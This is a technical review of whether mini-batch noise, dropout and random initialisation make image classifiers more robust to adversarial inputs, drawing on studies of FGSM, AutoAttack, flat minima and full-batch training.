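# Mini-batch noise, dropout and random initialisation in neural network training, and whether they protect against adversarial inputs

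## Adversarial inputs and the three sources of randomness in training

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known about the problem in deep networks since 2013, and the top-ranked defence on the usual benchmark still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong.

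When a network of this kind is trained, its weights start at random values, each update uses a random handful of examples, and a common technique called dropout switches off random parts of the network. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, each with its own accidental quirks. Adversarial inputs may exploit those quirks, which raises the question of whether randomness in training averages them out and leaves an attacker nothing to exploit.

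Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial inputs for deep networks. They found that many inputs built against one network also fooled others, although they had thought it natural to expect the exact alterations to be a random artifact of the training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then tested the hypothesis that individual models have "strange quirks" which disappear when many models are averaged. For this hypothesis to hold, weaknesses must differ from run to run, because averaging removes only what differs. A single trained network must also behave like an average of many, unless the defender trains many networks and averages them explicitly.

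### How a classifier learns, and where chance comes in

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The weights $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label $y$. It is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all its probability to the right class, and large when the network assigns high probability to a wrong one.

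Training searches for weights that make the average loss on the training set small. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step $t$ it takes a small random batch $B_t$ of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

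Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A batch might hold 128 images out of 50,000, so its gradient differs from the gradient on the whole training set, and this difference is called mini-batch noise. With uniform sampling, the noise averages to zero over all possible batches, which is why the method works, but on any single step it moves the weights differently than the full gradient would.

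The starting point $\theta_0$ is also random. If two units in the same layer began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients and remain identical. Drawing the initial weights at random, typically from a distribution centred on zero, prevents this.

Dropout adds randomness inside the network. At each training step, it sets the outputs of a new random subset of units, often half of a layer, to zero. One popular interpretation is that this trains a kind of average over many smaller subnetworks.

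A single number, the seed, can fix all of these choices. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network design five times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with different seeds for the batches, the initial weights and the dropout masks. Four runs ended with a test error of 0.77% and the fifth with 0.83%, a difference of six errors on a test set of 10,000 digits. Accuracy on clean digits hardly depends on the seed here, but networks with similar accuracy can still have quite different weaknesses, so these results are little evidence of how the seed affects vulnerability to attacks.

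### What an attacker does

Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make under a chosen norm, a rule for measuring size. Most work on images uses the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

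*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives one common definition of robustness as the average of this worst-case loss over the data. Researchers usually can't compute the true maximum for a large network, so they run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This figure can overstate the true robust accuracy but can't understate it, because the network may correctly classify an input under a weak attack and misclassify it under a stronger one.

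The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full budget, up or down, using the gradient at the original image to choose the direction that raises the loss. Iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. Because the loss surface is curved, the best direction at the start is often not the best for the whole distance, and the extra steps correct for this.

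Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows:

- A white-box attack uses the target's weights and computes gradients through them.
- A transfer attack does without the weights. The attacker trains a surrogate network, attacks that, and sends the result to the target.
- A query attack sends inputs to the target and works only from the outputs.
- An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence, and may use any of the methods above.

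Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers, like cryptographers, should assume an attacker knows how a defence works, and that testing against attackers who don't is close to worthless. Their reason is largely gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradient near each input without removing the adversarial inputs. FGSM and PGD then fail, and the network looks safe, but a transfer attack may still succeed because its gradients come from another network.

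### Why resisting noise differs from resisting an attacker

A network that classifies images correctly despite random static can still misclassify them after a much smaller deliberate change. A single linear unit is enough to show why.

Take a unit that multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight has magnitude $m$, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each input by $\varepsilon$, and so raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change then adds $\varepsilon m$ to the output, and the total shift is

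$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

If each input changes by the same size $\varepsilon$ but independent coin flips decide the signs, each contributes $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$ with equal chance, and most of the contributions cancel. The shift has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$.

An MNIST digit has $n = 784$ pixels. With $m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker shifts the output by $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$, while random signs typically shift it by $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 28 = 0.14$. Suppose the output feeds a yes-or-no classifier that gave the right answer a probability of 95%. A typical random change away from the right answer lowers that probability to about 94%, while the attacker's change lowers it to 27%.

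The gap is a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the size of the input. It is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and about 390 for a typical ImageNet photograph. Making many random attempts does not help much, because the chance that random signs achieve even half of the attacker's shift on 784 pixels is below one in $10^{42}$. Random testing is therefore a poor way to find adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

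Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough over small distances for the same sum to apply, with the input gradient in place of the weights. Early measurements fit this argument. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small network with two hidden layers and reduced its accuracy on the MNIST training digits to zero with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same network, random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

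Sutton, Zhou and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations much more thoroughly in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024). They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as large as the attack in Euclidean distance. For the median pair of classes, only 2.6% of the vulnerable images changed label under any of the 2,000 draws. They also proved that, near a locally flat decision boundary, the probability that a random perturbation causes an error shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

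The flat-boundary approximation breaks down for very large noise. When the noise was ten times the length of the attack, about 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images failed at least once, but a flat boundary at that distance would predict fewer than one in ten thousand. Either real boundaries curve a good deal, or the attack missed some shorter paths across them. On ImageNet, which has far more input dimensions, noise at ten times the length exposed only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one standard network and 1.4% for another. A network can therefore pass a test with heavy noise and still be open to attack on almost every image.

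### Training on noise and training on attacks

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with random noise protects a network against adversarial inputs. They used a maxout network, a design of that period, on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This is a large perturbation, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. The network made errors on 89.4% of the inputs attacked with FGSM. The researchers also trained one version with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added to each pixel at random, and another with noise drawn uniformly between those values.

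They also tried adversarial training, which generates adversarial inputs against the current network at every step and trains the network on them. Their version gave equal weight to the losses on the clean input and its adversarial counterpart.

| Training | Error on FGSM inputs | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random $\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
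| Uniform noise in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training with random input noise gave essentially no protection against adversarial inputs. In a linear unit, random changes to the input mostly cancel, so hard cases rarely arise during training and the network changes little. Sutton and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 a decade later. Training with even large random noise did not make the networks much less vulnerable to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy. Mini-batch noise and dropout disturb the weights and hidden units rather than the input, so their effect has to be tested separately.

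The 17.9% error rate is dated and makes the defence look stronger than it was. The network was both trained and tested against FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on this one-step attack because a network can learn to resist it while remaining vulnerable to others. The original results show signs of this. Attacks built on the undefended network and transferred to the adversarially trained one caused 19.6% errors, more than the white-box attack did. A white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do better, so the one-step attack was missing errors it could have caused.

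Later work found much worse results. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained on one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Across three seeds, they classified 84.89% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a much stronger test. With the same training at half that budget, accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.58%. Adding random noise to the image before taking the one-step attack prevented the collapse at 8/255 and gave 41.65%. But the noise helped by making adversarial training work, and the paper's own noise-free remedy did about as well, at 42.43%.

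Whether a run collapses can also depend on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast form of adversarial training that avoids collapse in only about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four test runs avoided collapse, with a robust accuracy of about 50%.

AutoAttack is now the standard test of adversarial robustness. It runs four different attacks in sequence, so that one can succeed where another fails (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, *Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). Three use gradients, including two versions of PGD, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all image classifiers without special robustness training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

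RobustBench is the main public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from it in July 2026. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. That network classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so the protection lowers clean accuracy by about six points. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy was 62.12% at a budget of 4/255.

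Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set both records in *MeanSparse* (2024). They added a step to adversarially trained networks that replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself, which blocks some of the small variations an attacker relies on. The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 73.71%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records have not changed recently.

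Accuracy on attacked images probably can't realistically reach 100%, because some of the images confuse people as well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from a small study that people would get about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right. The estimate assumes they would make no mistakes on the images the best network classified correctly.

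Almost any ordinary network scores under 10% accuracy on adversarial inputs, and the best specialised network scores about 75% on CIFAR-10. Any claim that randomness in training protects a network should be compared with these figures. Accuracy also depends on the attack's budget and norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget under the Euclidean norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

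### Chance that ends with training and chance that continues

Mini-batch noise, random initial weights and dropout in its usual form affect a network only during training. The trained network is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. A white-box attacker does not need to know the seed or the order of the batches, because the attacker can compute the gradient from the finished weights.

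Training randomness could still help in two ways. It might lead training to weights that make the network less sensitive to small input changes, in effect shrinking the $m$ in $\varepsilon m n$. That would raise robust accuracy, even under white-box attack. Or it might give each network different weaknesses, which wouldn't stop a white-box attacker but would hinder a transfer attacker, whose surrogate network was trained from a different seed.

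Run-time randomness is drawn afresh each time the network makes a prediction, for instance by adding new noise to every input. An attacker can know exactly how the system draws its random numbers without knowing the next draw. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a legitimate secret, because the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the network. They contrast it with a single random vector that a defender adds to every output. An attacker can find that vector by comparing the outputs with those of the undefended network, and then subtract it. A training seed is closer to that single vector than to a fresh draw, because its effects are fixed in the trained weights.

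Drawing new randomness for each prediction does not guarantee safety. An attacker can look for an input that fools the network on most draws, and the randomness may only make the gradient noisy and the search slower. RobustBench's maintainers ask for defences without run-time randomness because they hold that randomised defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, except where they come with a provable guarantee. Most users switch dropout off after training, which leaves a fixed network, but a defender can leave it on so that each prediction comes from a different random subnetwork.

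## Mini-batch noise and generalisation

Researchers have debated for about a decade whether mini-batch noise produces better weights. Nearly all of this work concerns generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered data, rather than robustness to adversarial inputs.

### The size of the noise

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, and $g$ for the average of these gradients over all $N$ examples. Their covariance matrix measures how much the examples disagree:

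$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i - g)(g_i - g)^\top$$

Averaging $B$ independent draws divides the covariance by $B$, so the gradient on a batch has covariance $\Sigma/B$. SGD multiplies this gradient by the learning rate $\eta$, which multiplies the covariance by $\eta^2$. Each step therefore adds noise to the weights with covariance

$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,\Sigma.$$

When no example appears twice in a batch, the exact result has an extra factor of $(N-B)/(N-1)$, which Mori and Ueda (2020) include in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*. The factor is close to 1 for small batches and reaches 0 when the batch is the whole training set.

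A smaller learning rate also needs more steps to cover the same ground. After $K$ steps, a steady gradient has moved the weights by $K\eta g$, so $s = K\eta$ is a fair measure of how far training has gone. If the noise is independent from step to step and $\Sigma$ changes little, the covariances add up:

$$K \cdot \frac{\eta^2}{B}\,\Sigma = s\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

Over a fixed span of training, the noise thus depends on the ratio $\eta/B$, which many papers call the temperature.

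With $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 128$, the ratio $\eta/B$ is $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Raising the batch size to 2,048 lowers it to $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$, a sixteenfold drop. The typical random displacement scales with the square root of the ratio, so it shrinks by a factor of four. Restoring the old ratio would require a learning rate of 1.6, at which training may diverge.

The independence assumption is only roughly true. Most training code shuffles the data and then uses every example once in each pass over the training set, called an epoch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that if the weights barely move during an epoch, the errors of the batches cancel by the end of it, to first order in the learning rate. The ratio $\eta/B$ is still a useful scale, but the noise moves the weights less than the sum above implies.

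### Flat minima

The best-known argument for mini-batch noise comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches holding 10% of the training data. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The networks fitted the training data almost equally well with both batch sizes, but all six had lower test accuracy with the large batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 points.

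The large-batch networks also ended up in much sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around the final weights for the largest rise in training loss. A shallow image network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones. They argue that the noise from small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss but not out of wide ones. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data, and in a wide valley a slight shift raises the loss only a little.

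This explanation depends on flatness being a good guide to generalisation, but the usual measures of flatness are flawed because they can give very different values for networks that compute the same function. For example, in a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, all the weights entering a hidden layer, including any constant terms, can be multiplied by 10 and the weights leaving it divided by 10 without changing the output for any input. The loss, however, becomes far more sensitive to small changes in the weights leaving the layer, so the network is measured as much sharper.

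Correcting for this doesn't fix the argument. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined measures that such rescaling leaves unchanged and found them to be poor indicators of generalisation in modern settings. They correlated with test performance in some narrow groups, such as ResNets (a standard design for image models) trained on CIFAR-10 with particular data augmentations, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared all the models together.

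Even if flatness did help, the user would still get the predictions of one network, not an average over the many similar networks around a flat minimum. Flatness also describes how little the loss changes when the weights change, not when an attacker changes the input.

### SGD as sampling from a distribution over networks

Bayesian statistics provides a closer link to averaging. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, given the data, and averages the predictions over this "posterior" distribution instead of choosing one set. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed that SGD can approximately sample from such a distribution.

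With a constant learning rate, SGD first heads towards a minimum and then bounces around it. Mandt and colleagues describe the bouncing under four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is roughly constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl, with a curvature matrix $A$.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian cloud centred on the minimum, and the covariance $V$ of the cloud satisfies

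$$AV + VA = \frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma.$$

For a single weight with curvature $a$ and gradient variance $\sigma^2$, this gives $V = \eta\sigma^2/(2aB)$. If $a$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight typically lies 0.020 from the minimum at a batch size of 128, and 0.005 at 2,048. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that brings the distribution of weights around the minimum as close as possible to the posterior.

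The assumptions are hard for deep networks to meet. Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that the early search for a minimum often violates them. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a report that two deep image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 often violated the assumptions about the noise and the loss. The cloud also surrounds only one minimum, while the true posterior of a deep network may spread over many.

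But suppose the assumptions hold. SGD still hands over one sample, not the average. If the final weights lie a small distance $\delta$ from the minimum $\theta^*$, the network's output is approximately

$$f_{\theta^* + \delta}(x) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta^*}(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Averaging the outputs of many samples removes the second term, because $\delta$ averages to zero. A single network keeps that term, and therefore its random quirks. Computing the average requires saving the weights at many points and combining them, which takes time because, under the same assumptions, each pass through the data yields at most about one independent sample. Most practitioners also reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, which shrinks the cloud towards a single point.

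### The implicit gradient penalty

Smith and colleagues explain the benefit of small batches in a way that hardly involves randomness. Let an epoch consist of $m = N/B$ batches with gradients $\hat g_1, \dots, \hat g_m$. By the time SGD reaches a later batch, the earlier ones have already moved the weights, so the later gradient is slightly different from its value at the start of the epoch. On average over all possible orders of the batches, these differences shift the weights by

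$$\frac{\eta^2}{4}\,\nabla \sum_{j \ne k} \hat g_j \cdot \hat g_k.$$

Infinitely small steps on the full training loss would produce the same sum with the terms $j = k$ included. SGD lacks those terms because no batch follows itself within an epoch. Leaving them out has the same effect as penalising the squared length of each batch gradient. To this order of approximation, the average path of SGD follows infinitely small steps on a modified loss:

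$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \|\hat g_k(\theta)\|^2$$

Averaging over random divisions of the data into batches shows the role of batch size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|g\|^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

The middle term penalises a steep overall slope and doesn't depend on the batch size. The last term penalises disagreement between the gradients of individual examples, and for small batches it grows with the ratio $\eta/B$. In the earlier example, its coefficient falls from $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ when the batch size rises from 128 to 2,048.

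The derivation requires $m\eta$ to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. For CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 128$, $m\eta$ is 39. The formula could therefore omit important higher-order effects, and the evidence for it is largely experimental.

In one experiment, they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate too low to generalise well, and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient for the penalty, 1/64, equalled the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, as the formula predicts. In another, they took 16 small steps on each batch before moving to the next. To first order, the noise depends only on the total step per batch, so this keeps the temperature the same but makes the penalty 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, despite 16 times as many updates. This is good evidence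 that temperature is not the whole explanation, at least for this network and dataset.

Mori and Ueda found some benefit from added noise. They combined the gradients of two independent batches with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, which multiplies the noise covariance by $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$ without changing $\eta$ or $B$. On CIFAR-10, batches of 5,000 with $\alpha = 10$, which multiplies the covariance by 181, reached 88.26% test accuracy, compared with 88.05% for the best ordinary small-batch training. The difference is within the spread between runs, but the added noise let large batches match the accuracy of small ones.

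The gradient penalty doesn't make the final network an average either, because the formula gives the mean position of the weights across many possible shuffles, and a real run follows only one. Smith and colleagues show that the penalty can arise without randomness, since going through the batches in a fixed order and then in reverse produces the same modified loss, to the same order of approximation.

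### Ensemble robustness

Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, tried to explain how networks can generalise well and yet be fragile under attack. They treat training as a random procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that could have produced many different networks. They divide the space of possible inputs into $K$ cells of similar inputs. For a training example $s$ in cell $C$, they find the input in that cell that changes the network's loss the most, and then average this change over training runs. The procedure has ensemble robustness $\bar\epsilon$ if, for every training example,

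$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Big[\max_{z \in C}\,\big|\ell(\mathcal{A}, s) - \ell(\mathcal{A}, z)\big|\Big] \le \bar\epsilon.$$

A smaller $\bar\epsilon$ means more robustness. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between a network's expected loss on new data and its training loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n M \bar\epsilon + 2M^2}{\delta n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The bound is loose. With $M = 1$, $n = 50{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a gap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zahavy and colleagues say that they did not aim for tight guarantees.

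The average over runs does not limit the damage to any particular network. If the worst nearby input raises the loss by 0.1 in nine runs and by 5 in a tenth, the average increase is 0.59, but an attacker can still raise the loss by 5 if the tenth network is the one deployed. The theorem also concerns the average loss on new data from the same source as the training data, and an attacker doesn't sample inputs from that source.

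Ensemble robustness takes the maximum for each run before averaging the scores, so each run has its own worst input. If 100 networks all failed on the same altered image, $\bar\epsilon$ could be the same as if each failed on a different one. Averaging their predictions might help a great deal if they failed on different images, but hardly at all if they failed on the same one. We therefore cannot tell from $\bar\epsilon$ whether the weaknesses of different runs cancel.

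The experiments leave it unclear whether averaging over runs adds much. Zahavy and colleagues trained many small networks on MNIST, using five seeds for each configuration, and estimated the worst input with a one-step linear approximation. For ordinary SGD, robustness in a single run correlated with generalisation almost as strongly (0.836) as robustness averaged over five runs (0.861).

### Training without the noise

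If mini-batch noise were essential, a network trained on exact gradients should generalise worse, however carefully the training is set up. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the gradient on all 50,000 images for each update.

Switching to the full batch without other changes lowered accuracy by about 20 points. But 300 epochs gave only 300 updates, compared with 117,000 for batches of 128, so the comparison did not separate the effect of less noise from that of much less training. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) had already argued that large-batch training needs more updates. Geiping and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs, raised the learning rate slowly at the start, and then added further changes one at a time.

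| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128, 300 epochs | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 75.42% |
| + 3,000 epochs and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 95.54% |
| + penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25. This makes full-batch training more stable, although some sudden jumps in loss remain. Longer training and clipping account for 18 of the 20 points, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation. Geiping and colleagues took the penalty from Smith and colleagues' modified loss and computed it over blocks of images that they never reshuffled. Adding it to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which makes sense if SGD already applies the penalty implicitly.

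These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each training image in advance and kept them fixed. Training was then deterministic given the starting weights, and it reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for SGD with retuned settings.

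This refutes the claim that image classifiers need mini-batch noise to generalise. SGD's small batches may still have a useful effect, because the last two points of accuracy came from a penalty that copies one of their effects. The method is also impractical, because it requires ten times as many passes through the data, and the deterministic version has ten times as many images in each pass. Simple substitutes for mini-batch noise worked poorly. Additive noise in the full gradient reduced accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

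### When the noise matters

Whether noise helps depends partly on how far the weights move during training. With some initial scalings, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Researchers call this lazy training. With other scalings, the weights change a lot and the network learns new features.

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, varied this scaling and the temperature $\eta/B$ together. They trained networks on two simple tasks, telling odd from even digits in MNIST and telling animals from everything else in CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its loss reached exactly zero, so that no run would perform worse merely because it stopped early.

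Errors were lowest in feature learning at a fairly high temperature, not far below the point where training diverges. In lazy training, the results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, more noise made a convolutional network worse when it was trained on 1,024 images. With more images, the error first rose with temperature and then fell.

The amount of data also affected how much noise was needed to change test error. In lazy training, the temperature at which noise began to have an effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halved it. Sclocchi and colleagues attribute this to noise adding weight in directions irrelevant to the task, rather than to flat minima. The useful weights must then grow larger before the network fits every example, so training takes longer. Their evidence comes from small two-class problems, but their findings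 may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

The effect of batch size also depends on the number of passes through the data. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared repeated training on a small dataset with training that uses each example only once. They trained an image network on a synthetic set of five million CIFAR-like pictures, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. When the data repeated, small batches eventually performed better. In a single pass, larger batches always gave a lower loss after the same number of updates.

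They also switched some runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the beginning. At equal loss, the predictions of a switched network and a large-batch network differed about as much as those of two large-batch networks with different seeds. The earlier noise therefore had no lasting effect on the network's predictions beyond the variation caused by changing the seed.

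### Small batches in language models

Developers usually train language models on most of their data only once, so the single-pass results are the relevant ones. But Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of updates, when a run with a batch size of 512 has used eight times as much text as one with a batch size of 64. This comparison isolates the effect of noise well, but a developer with a fixed amount of text can't use it to choose a batch size.

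*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) compared batch sizes on equal amounts of text. For GPT-2 with 124 million weights, a batch size of 1 reached about the same loss as a batch size of 512. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam with a batch size of 1 beat a standard large-batch setup, although the researchers had not tuned that setup.

Earlier studies had often found small batches worse, and Marek and colleagues trace much of this to one setting of Adam. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a number called $\beta_2$ controls how quickly old values fade. With small batches, each step covers less text, so the same $\beta_2$ averages over too little of it. They keep the averaging time constant in words of text rather than steps, using

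$$\beta_2^{\text{new}} = \beta_2^{\,B_{\text{new}}/B}.$$

Going from a batch size of 512 to 1 changes $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.9999. This correction alone brought batches of 16 and 32 level with batches of 128 and 256 in a setup where the smaller batches had previously done worse. Marek and colleagues suggest that small batches do well because many short steps are easier to get right than a few long ones. They don't attribute the result to noise leading the model to a better solution.

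Noise may still affect properties that the loss doesn't capture. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, extended Smith and colleagues' type of analysis to Adam. Without noise, Adam's memory of past gradients adds a term proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}$$

times a measure of gradient size, where $\beta_1$ controls the running average of the gradients themselves. A positive coefficient favours flatter regions and a negative one favours sharper regions. With Adam's usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the coefficient is $9 - 999 = -990$. Mini-batch noise adds a term that pushes the other way.

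As a result, the effect of raising $\beta_2$ reverses with batch size. In the theory, the reversal occurs near a batch size of $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/\|g\|^2$, where the variance of the batch gradient is half the squared length of the true gradient. A higher $\beta_2$ should lead to flatter regions below that batch size and sharper ones above it. Cattaneo and Shigida found the predicted reversal in a small language model trained over many epochs until it overfitted, and again in a model with 280 million weights after a single pass through about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

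The derivation drops several terms, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It also relies on sharpness as its measure, so the problems with that measure apply here too. Cattaneo and Shigida care about sharpness after a single pass because other work has linked it to how much a model forgets in later training and how much performance it loses when developers store its weights at lower precision.

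## Mini-batch noise and attacks

Several researchers have argued that mini-batch noise should make networks harder to attack. In their view, the noise steers training towards flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. They argue that this flatness also brings input smoothness, meaning that the loss and its gradient change slowly as the input changes. An attacker would then have to alter the input more to change the network's answer.

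### From flat weights to smooth inputs

The link between weights and inputs comes from the first layer, which multiplies the two together. Let this layer compute $h = Wx$, let $q$ be either the loss or one of the network's outputs, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of $q$ with respect to $h$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W q = \delta x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x q = W^\top \delta.$$

The weight gradient has length $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$. The input gradient has length at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. Combining the two gives

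$$\|\nabla_x q\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W q\|.$$

If $\|W\| = 2$ and $\|x\| = 10$, for example, the input gradient is at most a fifth as long as the weight gradient.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to connect flat minima with smooth functions. When a network with a squared loss fits every training example exactly, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions equals the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient is therefore small on average at a flat minimum, and the inequality then limits the output's gradient with respect to the input.

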